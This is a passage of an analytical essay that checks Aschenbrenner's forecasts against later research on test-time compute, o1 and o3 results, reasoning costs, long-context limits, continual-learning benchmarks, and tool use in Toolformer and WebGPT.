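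Aschenbrenner based his estimate of how much the extra thinking would help on results from Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and each tries to connect two opposite sides. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex with AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing against itself. Before each move, the program also runs a tree search, which explores possible continuations and uses the network to judge them. A bigger search uses more compute during play, and a bigger or longer-trained network uses more compute during training.

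Jones took networks trained on a 9×9 board and varied the search from 1 to 512 positions. A weaker network with a larger search could match a stronger network with a smaller one. Each tenfold increase in training compute replaced about a fifteenfold increase in test-time compute, so 1 OOM of training compute was equivalent to about 1.2 OOMs of test-time compute. Four OOMs of extra test-time compute would then be equivalent to 4/1.2, or about 3.3, OOMs of training compute, which Aschenbrenner rounded to three.

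This calculation extrapolates beyond the experiment. A search of 512 positions is only 2.7 OOMs larger than a search of one, so nobody had observed a four-OOM trade even in Hex. The benefit of a larger search also followed an S-shaped curve for any one network, flattening out at the top.

There are also reasons to doubt that the rate carries over to language models. Hex has exact rules, moves that a program can simulate without error, and a clear winner, all of which are missing when a model writes a business plan. AlphaZero also trains its network together with a search, whereas GPT-4 had learned to predict text. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found that playing strength rose much more slowly with training compute in Connect Four and Pentago than in Hex. Jones warned that the smoothness of the results could be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules.

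Jones had expected the trade to be less favourable to training, because test-time compute seemed much cheaper. Jones's explanation for the result was that search during play only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve the network's play in every position it might meet. The same reasoning applies to a language model working on a single question, so it gives some grounds for expecting a similar trade, though not for expecting the same rate.

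### Ways to spend compute on one answer

A language model can use extra test-time compute in several ways. It can write a longer chain of thought, in which later steps may correct earlier ones. It can also answer the same question many times, and the system then submits either the most common answer or the one a verifier picks as best. The verifier may be another model or an automatic test. A search can also apply the verifier to partial solutions, dropping weak lines of reasoning early and continuing the promising ones.

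Suppose a model solves a problem in one attempt out of 50. In 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%, and in 500 a correct attempt is almost certain. Only about 2% of the attempts would be right, though, so a vote would still fail if the wrong answers tend to agree. A reliable verifier would find a correct answer if there was one, so the value of extra sampling depends heavily on whether there is a reliable way to check answers.

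Programming problems usually come with example tests, which makes them well suited to sampling. DeepMind's AlphaCode wrote huge numbers of candidate programs, discarded those that failed the examples and submitted up to ten of the rest. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports that the share of problems solved rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of samples. A model with 300 million parameters and a million samples beat a model with 9 billion parameters and a thousand samples. Each sample from the smaller model takes about a thirtieth as much compute, so its million samples took about 33 times as much compute as the larger model's thousand. If both models had trained on the same amount of text, the smaller one would have needed about a thirtieth of the training compute. Under that assumption, about 1.5 OOMs more sampling compute replaced about 1.5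 OOMs of training compute, a slightly better rate than in Hex.

Verifiers produced a similar trade on maths. In one case that Davidson and colleagues surveyed, a model with 6 billion parameters outscored one with 175 billion on grade-school problems when a verifier chose among 100 of the smaller model's answers. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why verification matters more as the test-time budget grows. In supporting experiments on maths problems, with models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, the advantage of methods with a verifier or reinforcement learning over methods that only imitate good solutions widened as the budget rose.

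The best-known measurement from before the first reasoning models is *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), published a few weeks before OpenAI released o1. It compared searching with a verifier that scores each step to having the model revise its own answers, and found that the better method depended on the difficulty of the question. Choosing a method to suit each question matched the results of picking the best of many samples, with less than a quarter of the compute. On problems that a small model could sometimes solve, giving it extra test-time compute let it beat a model 14 times larger at the same total compute per question. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, later reported in *Scaling test-time compute* that Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters could outscore versions with 8 and 70 billion on a 500-question maths test.

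The condition that a small model can sometimes solve the problem is important. In a lecture, Berkeley researcher Charlie Snell went through results by difficulty. On medium and hard questions, a step-by-step search beat picking the best complete answer. Snell's paper *Scaling Test-Time Compute* reported that every method struggled on the hardest questions. On easy ones, the search showed signs of over-optimising, meaning that it began to find wrong answers that the verifier scored highly. More sampling makes this worse, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a wrong answer that the verifier scores highly.

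*Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares a single long chain of reasoning with a batch of short ones on maths problems, using a model with 32 billion parameters. The long chain reached a given accuracy with fewer tokens, but the batch could reach it up to 1.6 times faster because the short chains can run in parallel.

### o1 and o3

OpenAI released an early version of o1 on 12 September 2024, three months after Aschenbrenner published his essays. Reinforcement learning had taught the model to correct its mistakes and try another approach when the current one failed. These skills are close to the "outer loop" of planning and checking that he had said models needed to learn.

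The largest gains were in competition maths. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives results on the 2024 AIME, a 15-question exam for the strongest American high-school students. GPT-4o solved about 12% of the problems. o1 solved 74% with a single answer per problem, 83% with a vote among 64 answers and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 answers. A vote among 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score only to 13%, so sampling helped more when the model already found the right answer often. Voting added far less to either model's score than the move from GPT-4o to o1 did.

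On the GPQA science questions, the score rose from 51% to 77%, which put o1 ahead of the PhD holders whom OpenAI had recruited to take the test. Physics improved most, from 60% to 93%, while chemistry went from 40% to 65% and biology only from 62% to 69%. OpenAI did not conclude that o1 was more capable than a PhD in general, and on some writing tasks human raters did not prefer its answers to GPT-4o's.

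A programming contest shows more clearly how much depends on choosing well among candidate answers. OpenAI entered a version of o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under the rules for human contestants, with 50 submissions allowed per problem. The system wrote many programs, chose which to submit using tests and a learned score, and earned 213 points, compared with the 156 it would have earned by choosing at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it would have scored 362 without any selection, above the gold-medal line. The system had therefore written correct programs that it often could not identify.

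OpenAI also published a chart of o1's AIME score against test-time compute. The horizontal axis has no numbers, but Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) interprets it as covering a factor of about 100, over which the score rose from around 20% to around 80%. On a logarithmic axis the points form a roughly straight line, so each gain of about 30 points required ten times as much compute. This trend can't continue for long because the score can't exceed 100%.

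o1's successor, o3, followed within months. OpenAI used ten times as much compute for o3's reasoning training as for o1's, according to The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* lists o3's scores as 88% on GPQA and 25% on FrontierMath, a set of problems that can take expert mathematicians hours each. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to work out a new rule each time, o3 scored 88%, against 75% for an average paid human worker. o1 had scored only modestly on the same kind of puzzle, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* reported, and some readers had taken that as a sign that the method worked only for maths and code.

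### How much came from the longer answers

Aschenbrenner's forecast was about using more compute at test time, and o1 combined that with new training. Epoch AI split the tenfold gain evenly between the two, which probably gives the training too much credit. Even with its thinking mode off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote answers two to three times as long as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, so some of the gain attributed to training came from longer answers.

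The philosopher Toby Ord tried to correct for this in *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference*, a post from October 2025. He plotted the newer model's score against the logarithm of the number of tokens it wrote, drew a line through the points, and looked at how far below the line the older model fell. That distance is the improvement from training at the same answer length. The rest of the improvement came with longer answers.

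| Test | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer answers (points) | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On this accounting, Aschenbrenner was right about where the gains would come from. But the split is better at separating costs than causes. The older model could not have reached the upper end of the line by writing 30 times as much, because it had not learned to use an answer that long. As Ord acknowledges, training made the extra length useful. The analysis also depends on one pair of models and assumes that the newer one was developed from the older one.

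The gains were largest where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's longest thinking setting gave a compute-equivalent gain four times as large on a mock AIME as on GPQA. Reasoning models barely improved on ordinary ones in tests of creative fiction and of identifying where a photograph was taken. In Epoch AI's later analysis, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), three of four measures of ability showed a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived, then progress two to three times as fast as before. Those three rely heavily on programming and maths. The exception was a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that gives a model five attempts and no outside tools.

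When performance improves slowly with scale, any gain expressed as equivalent compute looks larger, including the gains from longer reasoning. Snell (2026) argues in *Moving Computation From Pretraining to Test-time* that on the hardest reasoning tasks, performance improves far too slowly with pre-training alone to reach a useful level at a practical model size.

### The exchange rate for language models

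Once there were many reasoning models on the market, researchers could repeat Jones's comparison for language models. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) grouped models by training compute and compared how many tokens the best of each group needed to reach the same score. To reach 70% on GPQA, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed about 111,000 tokens, and models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 OOMs, but 1.6 million is about 14 times 111,000, which is 1.2 OOMs, the same as the rate in Hex.

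The match is partly luck. It comes from one score on one test, and the groups mix models from different companies and dates. On a test of reasoning over long documents, the rate was about 1 OOM for 1 OOM. Smaller models also usually need less compute per token, so measuring the rate in tokens makes the trade look a little worse than it is. Still, these results support Aschenbrenner's guess about the rate, because it held up for science questions as well as for a board game.

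The claimed size of the trade has held up less well. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores stopped rising past a certain number of tokens in every period studied, and that models with more training compute scored higher at any token budget. Ruiloba Portilla took this as evidence against the idea that extra reasoning could make a model trained on 10^24 FLOP equal to one trained on 10^27, the same three-OOM gap Aschenbrenner hoped to cover. However, the number of tokens at which scores peak has generally grown over time, so later models can use budgets that would have been wasted on earlier ones.

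Larger models also often gain more from each extra token. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b took about nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b, released on the same day. On a test of scientific programming, the larger model's score rose about five times as much per additional token. AlphaCode showed a similar pattern in 2022, when bigger models improved more with each additional sample. But on a test of agents following customer-service rules, gpt-oss-20b gained more than the larger model. Test-time compute and training compute are therefore partly complements. A lab that wants the most from longer reasoning on hard tasks also needs a bigger model. Adding the two gains as if they were independent, as readers of the OOM count might, will give a poor estimate.

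### Where more reasoning stops helping

AISI researchers McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured diminishing returns in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, much larger token budgets than testers normally allow. The models could submit an answer, keep working and submit again. The last column of the table divides each gain by the increase in budget, measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs).

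| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per OOM (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
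| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The small gain on TerminalBench is misleading because the budget hardly grew and all six models were still improving at the limit. On HealthBench, by contrast, the budget grew more than 600-fold and scores stayed almost flat. In some runs, a model found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

Two features of the experiment make longer runs look more useful than they would be in practice. A run counted as a success if any submission was right, even if the model later submitted a different answer. In half of the runs, the model was also told whether each submission was correct, which nearly doubled the gain on Humanity's Last Exam, from 8.3 points to 15.5. The FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems, and the gain varied across models by about as much as its own size. Even so, the order of the tests by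 size of gain matches other evidence. AISI concluded that compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little when feedback is weak or missing.

Translation is one task with weak feedback. *The Price of Reasoning* (2026) tested small Qwen models on about 18,100 sentence pairs. Models that reasoned at test time without being trained to do so wrote 145% to 230% more tokens than models trained with reasoning, and their translations scored about a point lower. Even training with reasoning brought only marginal improvements.

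Testing a model at a single reasoning budget can hide what it can do with more time, or wrongly suggest that more time would help. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown argued for publishing full curves of score against compute in a 2026 talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*.

### What the reasoning costs

Developers pay for training once and can spread the cost over every user, but they pay for reasoning with each question. Ord's examples needed 10 to 30 times as much compute per answer, and he noted that the largest AI companies were already starting to spend more on serving customers than on training. If most future progress came from longer reasoning, each improvement would make the product more expensive to run, and Aschenbrenner didn't discuss who would pay for a model to reason for a month.

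Epoch AI replied that the cost burden may not last. In April 2025, a model needed about 43 million tokens to reach 27% on FrontierMath. In December, a newer one needed about 5 million. The newer model cost more per token, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimated very roughly that the general trend is a five- to tenfold drop in cost each year. At the fast end of that range, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years.

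Ruiloba Portilla estimated that the cost of a broad set of tests fell 73-fold per year at the median, but other ways of averaging the same data gave figures from 27-fold to 32,000-fold. Epoch AI warned that such trends may overstate the abilities of cheap models, which developers often train on a stronger model's answers and which tend to do better on benchmarks than in practice. Neither estimate covers the first use of a new ability, which stays expensive.

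Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, distinguishes two reasons for rising token use in *Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use*. The first is that models are doing larger tasks. An agent that uses ten times as many tokens on a job that would take a person ten times as long is just as efficient as before, and its cost relative to a human's wages is the same. The second, more worrying reason is that a model improves only by using more tokens on jobs of the same size, which stops being economical once its cost approaches a person's. AISI found that token use grows roughly in proportion to the human time a task takes, which suggests that much of the recent growth comes from larger tasks, at least in programming and cybersecurity.

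### Hard mathematics

On the day o1 came out, Brown wrote that it thinks for seconds but OpenAI wanted later versions to think for "hours, days, even weeks". His examples of answers worth paying for, quoted in *o1* (2024), included a cancer drug and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. A proof produced with AI arrived in November 2026.

By then reasoning models were producing many new mathematical results. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 open problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported that month. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on about one in eleven. A month later, a research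 system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. The Quantum Insider reported in November 2026 that the system found the proof on the third day of a run.

These results are strong evidence that a model can now reason about a difficult problem for far longer than the few minutes Aschenbrenner credited to GPT-4. But they come from mathematics, the field most favourable to long reasoning, because a proof is right or wrong, a program can often check it, and a failed attempt uses only compute. About 45% of OpenAI's papers came with proof code that a computer can verify, according to the Xena Project, a group that works on formal mathematics. There is no such check for a week of office work, and the model also has to know the company, the people and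 what they have already tried.

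## Long context, memory and learning a job

An agent that can reason for days may still lack the information to tell why the company using it dropped a supplier, or what a particular manager means by a short report. This is the onboarding problem. Aschenbrenner hoped to solve it with a context window long enough to hold the company's documents, chat history and code, and he expected this fix alone to be "a huge unlock".

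### What a longer window changes

A model can use anything in its context window for the current task. It can follow a style guide, copy the format of an example or apply a rule it wasn't trained on. Researchers call this in-context learning. It doesn't change the model's weights, so the next session starts without that information unless a person or program puts the text back in the window.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of learning across related work assignments, has a compact way to write this down. An agent has weights θ and a stored state *s*, which covers notes, saved procedures and anything else outside the weights. After some experience *e*, an update rule U produces new values of both:

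(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e)

Further training changes θ. If developers freeze the model, θ′ equals θ, and all lasting learning has to come from changes to *s*. A longer window lets the model read more of *s* at once but does not add anything to it.

Aschenbrenner's best evidence for long context was a test with Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. Google's researchers put a textbook and a dictionary of Kalamang into the context window of Gemini 1.5 Pro. By his account, the model learned from the textbook about as well as a person could and translated from English into Kalamang at a human level. He thought it would have learned much less if the textbook had only been part of its pre-training data.

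The result is good evidence that a model can learn something from its context window that its weights don't contain. But the case was favourable, because someone had already written down what a learner of Kalamang needs to know, and all of it fitted in the window. Few companies have a textbook on themselves, and much of what an experienced employee knows is in old messages or not written down.

Aschenbrenner recognized part of this limit in a footnote about training data. He wrote that people turn what they read into long-term skill by practising, and that models had no equivalent way to move in-context learning "back to the weights". He hoped synthetic data and reinforcement learning would provide one. He did not mention the problem when he proposed long context as the answer to onboarding.

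### Fetching the right text

A system can also leave most documents outside the context window and fetch only the relevant passages, which researchers call retrieval. RETRO, a system from 2021, stores many short passages in a database. It finds the ones most similar to the current text and lets the model use them to predict the next token.

Davidson and colleagues included RETRO in their survey. Its developers added retrieval to already pre-trained models, which took less than 3.3% of the pre-training compute and less than 10% extra compute per answer. They measured how well the models predicted four kinds of text.

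| Text | Comparison | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Wikitext103 (Wikipedia articles) | 172 million parameters with retrieval beat 7.5 billion without | At least 43 |
| C4 (web pages) | 425 million beat 7.5 billion | 17 |
| C4 (web pages) | 172 million beat 1.5 billion | 8 |
| Curation Corpus (news summaries) and LAMBADA (last words of passages) | Almost no difference | Almost none |

The spread probably depends on whether the database holds text similar to what the model has to predict. A company's own files would then be well suited to retrieval, since a model is unlikely to have seen them in training. But predicting the next word of a document is very different from doing the work it describes.

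Tests in a simulated bank give a better idea of how much having the right documents helps. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) used the banking tasks of τ-bench, in which an agent serves a customer played by another model. The agent gets no rules in advance and has to find them by searching about 700 policy documents. The best published success rates were around 25%. When testers put the documents needed for each task straight into the prompt, the best models still reached only about 40%. Perfect retrieval would therefore add roughly 15 points, and the models would still fail about 60% of the tasks.

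### How much of the window models can use

The longest context windows have hardly grown since Aschenbrenner wrote. Gemini 1.5 Pro already accepted more than a million tokens in 2024, and *Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and colleagues, 2026) reports windows of up to a million tokens for models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. However, models have become better at using the space.

Qin and colleagues recount two poor early results, both from 2024. One team found that models did worse when the key information was in the middle of a long text. Another built RULER, a set of search and counting tasks of adjustable length, and found that most models could use no more than about half of their advertised context window. By 2026 the leading models had nearly reached the maximum score on RULER, according to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026), but not on *Oolong* (2025), which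 requires a model to combine information from many parts of a text. The table gives scores on Oolong's synthetic tasks.

| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 56.8 | 25.1 |

All four models accept at least 200,000 tokens, so these losses occur well within their context windows. The two Gemini models score almost the same on short texts but 37 points apart on the longest, which suggests that training can recover much of the loss.

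Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on easy tasks. Chroma sells a retrieval database, so it gains if customers distrust long context windows. But researchers at LMU Munich and Adobe also found large drops in performance, in a test where the question shares no keywords with the passage that answers it. Nikolay Savinov of Google DeepMind, cited in The Decoder's *Yet another study finds that overloading LLMs with information leads to worse results*, attributes the problem to models having to divide their attention across the whole input, and says that cutting irrelevant text therefore always helps.

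A long-context test can be hard because of what the text contains as well as its length. Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, gave models about 128,000 tokens of random words and asked for a run of consecutive words that met a condition, such as being in alphabetical order. The leading models did well on several of the simplest versions, but their scores collapsed when the text also contained decoys, such as runs with a single pair of words out of order. Most models also did much worse when asked for every matching run instead of any one, although the text contained exactly one in both cases. Part of the difficulty comes from the set-up. The models could write at most 16,000 tokens, which left little room to check a list that long, and an agent able to run code could solve the task with a short program.

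Qin and colleagues used real documents of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens and 6,550 questions about them. For each question, they identified the passages that support the answer, then measured three things besides length. *Scope* is the share of the document those passages take up. *Dispersion* is the share of the irrelevant text that lies between the first and last of those passages. *Depth* is the number of steps in the longest chain of reasoning from the passages to the answer.

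Suppose a 100,000-token document has two relevant passages of 500 tokens each, one starting at token 10,000 and the other ending at token 60,000. Scope is 1,000/100,000, or 1%. The gap between the passages contains 49,000 of the document's 99,000 irrelevant tokens, so dispersion is about 0.49.

Among questions on documents of similar length, greater scope, dispersion and depth were all associated with lower scores. Length also mattered more when the evidence was scattered. Going from a fairly short document to a fairly long one of the same kind lowered the predicted score by 1.1 points at low dispersion and by 2.0 points at high dispersion. The second drop, which Qin and colleagues describe as sharp, is small next to the losses on Oolong. They tested only four models, two of them small open ones, and the correlation does not prove that scattered evidence causes the failures. If scattered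 evidence does cause them, onboarding is a hard case, because the reason for a company's decision may be spread over dozens of messages from different years.

### The continual-learning objection

Some readers of Aschenbrenner complained in 2024 that long context windows were already helping less than they had expected. They said that for programmers using an AI assistant, a longer window mostly reduced the need to move relevant code next to the cursor. They doubted that a larger window would help a model that could not keep track of what it was doing.

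Patel turned this kind of frustration into a broader argument in a June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays. He rated them five out of ten and complained that they didn't improve. A human editor gets better by noticing small things, working out what the audience likes and correcting mistakes, while a user can only keep rewriting the model's instructions. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes on what went wrong, which wouldn't teach anyone to play, however good the notes were.

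He conceded that models do learn within a session. When he co-wrote an essay with one, its suggestions were bad at first but became good after he rewrote a few paragraphs himself. That improvement was lost when the session ended.

Keeping one session open works only until the context window fills up. At Aschenbrenner's rate of 100 tokens a minute, a month of full-time thought takes 960,000 tokens, which just fits in a million-token window, and six months takes nearly six million. Agents use tokens much faster than that, although part of their total is rereading. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code therefore compact their history by replacing it with a summary. Patel found that Claude Code would sometimes undo an improvement they had worked hard on together, because the summary had left out the reason for it. He expected summaries to work even less well outside programming, where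 less of the work exists as text.

Patel estimated a 50% chance that by 2032 models would be able to learn office work as easily and quickly as a person. That is five years after the date Aschenbrenner gave for the drop-in remote worker. In a later piece for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel predicted that a lab would soon release something called continual learning and that it would be progress, but that matching people might take another five to ten years.

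Most people who replied accepted that the problem exists but disputed its size. A co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, commented below the essay that labs could start by fine-tuning their models every week, and later every day, on data from real work. He put the chance of solving the problem by the end of 2028 at 50%, because he expected AI to be speeding up AI research by then.

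In a comment on the same Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Greenblatt disagreed with Patel about reinforcement learning. He argued that people probably learn on the job by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is close to what reinforcement learning does. Models are worse at judging their own work and need far more examples, but he thought both were differences of degree and that models were already improving. He thought ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would fix models' performance on Patel's podcast tasks, and that nobody had yet made this easy for customers. He also doubted that learning was the main bottleneck in most work, since in software engineering models fell short of what a person could do in three hours, too little time for on-the-job experience to matter much.

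Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, was also less sceptical than Patel, partly because once he has worked out how to get AI to do a task, it can keep doing it. This argument holds for a fixed procedure, such as converting files to a house format, but it is weaker for an editor who has to keep up with changing tastes.

Much of this dispute depends on how much of a job people can put into words. If most of it can be written down, a model with frozen weights could learn the job from well-organized notes, and Aschenbrenner's fix is incomplete but broadly right. If the important part is more like playing the saxophone, which written instructions alone can't teach, the weights have to change while the agent works, and he offered no method for that.

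### Ways of carrying experience forward

By late 2026 developers had tried several ways of keeping what an agent learns. The simplest is to keep the full history in the context window until it no longer fits. Compaction saves space but loses detail. In one measurement that Tablan and colleagues cite, it lost 60% of the facts in the history and silently dropped some instructions about how to behave. An agent can also keep a notepad and edit it as it works, or a separate program can extract memories from each step and fetch the relevant ones later.

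Other methods change the network. In test-time training, a model adjusts some of its weights, or a trainable memory attached to them, to fit the text it is reading. Developers can also continue training the model on records of the agent's work. This can cause catastrophic forgetting, a problem researchers described in neural networks in 1989, in which new training overwrites earlier skills. Tablan and colleagues also point to the cost of the training and of testing the model for safety again after every update.

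*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) proposes a compromise that leaves the base model unchanged. One loop updates the stored knowledge after each task, and a slower loop uses the results of those tasks to improve the rules for what to store. The same overview acknowledges that current agents cannot reliably improve from experience over a long deployment.

### Tests of improvement with experience

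A strong model may do well on the tenth task simply because it is a strong model. To separate learning from ability, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, ran each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh on every problem. They divided the difference by the room the system had to improve:

normalised gain = (score with experience − score afresh) / (maximum score − score afresh)

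A system that scores 0.4 afresh and 0.55 with experience, out of a possible 1, has a gain of 0.15/0.6, or 25%.

One of the six tests uses a database of product reviews with unhelpful table names and prices stored in different formats. The agent answers 40 questions about it and scores higher if it uses fewer queries, so remembering how the tables work helps. Halfway through, the names and formats change, and the agent has to notice that some of its knowledge is out of date. The results table gives the average normalised gain across all six tests, in per cent.

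| How the system keeps its experience | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the window | 20.1 | 25.4 | 6.2 |
| Notepad that the model edits | 7.8 | 18.2 | 9.4 |
| Extracted memories (Mem0) | 20.2 | – | – |
| Playbook updated after each problem (ACE) | 8.6 | – | – |
| Coding agent with compaction (Codex or Claude Code) | 14.6 | 23.9 | – |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history beats dedicated memory systems. That is true of most of these pairs, but Mem0 matched the full history with GPT-5.4, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better with a notepad. The margins of error range from about 3 to 9 points. No system captured much more than a quarter of the available improvement, and on three of the six tests even the top-ranked system hardly learned. The systems often kept early mistakes after feedback had contradicted them. The benchmark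 also favors the full-history method because each test has only tens of problems, a much shorter record than months on a job would produce.

Tablan and colleagues, who work for The Memory Company and tested its own memory system, reported larger gains on the simulated bank. After each conversation, the agent saved a short rule to a store it could search in later conversations. Each of the 97 tasks came up four times. When the agent learned only whether it had succeeded, the open model Mistral Large did 1.6 times as well as without memory. When it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure, it did 2.6 times as well. With such corrections, Claude Sonnet 5 went from 24.8% to 39.7%.

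These figures are for an agent repeating a task after someone has given it the answer, which is closer to remembering a case than to getting better at banking. The feedback was also always correct, while a customer's may not be. Even so, the experiment shows that written lessons can help a lot, even when a different model wrote them. Mistral Large improved by 22 points when it read Sonnet 5's notes, and Sonnet 5 improved by 7 points when it read Mistral's. A company that switched models could therefore keep some of what its old agent had learned.

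*Continual Learning Exam* comes closest to the way work builds up in a real job. Each of its 120 tasks has five linked assignments. In one task, an engineer's team uses an old version of a processor design. The agent lists the later fixes that affect it, then uses that list to diagnose a faulty counter, adapt the fixes, get security approval and write a notice for customers. The agent must meet every requirement on a checklist, which averages 27 items, to unlock the next assignment.

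The best system, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5, passed 42% of the 600 assignments with one attempt at each, and 48% when it could revise a failed attempt after feedback. It finished all five assignments in 28 of the 120 tasks. Across 17 systems, the chance to revise added a median of 5.3 points.

These scores do not isolate learning, because a failed assignment also fails every later one in the same task. With revision allowed, Opus 5 passed 86% of first assignments. In tasks where it had passed every earlier assignment, it passed 66% of second assignments, 69% of third, 85% of fourth and 70% of fifth. The rates don't fall steadily even though the checklists get longer, but this could be because only the tasks that suit the agent reach the later assignments. A fair test would wipe the stored knowledge before each task and compare the scores. The benchmark's developers suggest this test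 but did not run it.

All three experiments kept the weights frozen, so they provide little evidence about the weekly or daily fine-tuning that the *AI 2027* author expected, or about Greenblatt's idea of reinforcement learning from feedback at work.

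## Tools and the use of a computer

An agent that knows how a company works still has to take actions such as looking up an order, correcting a spreadsheet or sending a reply. A language model only writes text, so a program has to turn some of that text into actions.

### One tool call

Suppose a model is writing that 400 of 1,400 people passed a test, and it needs the percentage. It writes a request that names a calculator and gives 400/1400 as the input. The program running the model pauses it, does the division and inserts 0.29 into the text. The model then continues and writes "29%". Because the program runs the calculator, the model only has to learn when to make a request and how to phrase it.

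Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, taught this to GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters. They had the model insert possible requests into ordinary web text, ran each request, and checked whether the result made the next words easier to predict. They kept a request only if

(prediction error without the result) − (prediction error with the result) ≥ a set threshold

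For example, asking for the length of the Nile just before a sentence that gives it scored 2.08. Dividing 85 by 23 in a sentence about "85 patients (23%)" scored −0.02, because the quotient does not help predict the text that follows. Schick and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on the text with the useful requests left in. Davidson and colleagues estimate that this took about 0.1% as much compute as pre-training.

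The tools were a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search, a question-answering system and a translator. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on five of the tests.

| Test | GPT-J | After training, tools off | After training, tools on | GPT-3 (175 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts (T-REx) | 31.9 | 34.9 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Arithmetic problems (ASDiv) | 7.5 | 14.8 | 40.4 | 14.0 |
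| Date questions (Dateset) | 3.9 | 5.9 | 27.3 | 0.8 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 43.9 | 46.7 | 48.8 | 65.9 |
| German questions about English text (MLQA) | 16.5 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 1.1 |

The gains are large where the tool supplies what the model lacks. No amount of pre-training on old text can give a model today's date, and GPT-3 did worse than GPT-J on the date questions. The compute-equivalent gain of over 20 that Davidson and colleagues give for these questions therefore reflects only how much more training compute GPT-3 used than GPT-J.

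The tools helped less on other tasks. The search engine often returned poor matches, and the model could make only one request per question, so it could not try a better search. GPT-3, with far more knowledge in its weights, scored much higher on trivia. On German questions, the translator added 1.6 points, but fine-tuning had already lowered the score by 4.6, possibly because the web text differed from GPT-J's original training data. Models with fewer than about 775 million parameters gained little from any tool except the search engine.

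### A browser as a tool

A browser is harder to use than a calculator because the right next step depends on the current page. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only browser. At each step the model received a written summary that included the question and the text of the current page, and it replied with a command such as "search", "follow a link", "scroll" or "save a quotation". After at most 100 actions it wrote an answer from the quotations it had saved.

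GPT-3 needed training to use the browser because it did not know the format of the commands. Nakano and colleagues recorded about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser and fine-tuned the model on them. Davidson and colleagues estimate that this fine-tuning took about 0.01% as much compute as pre-training.

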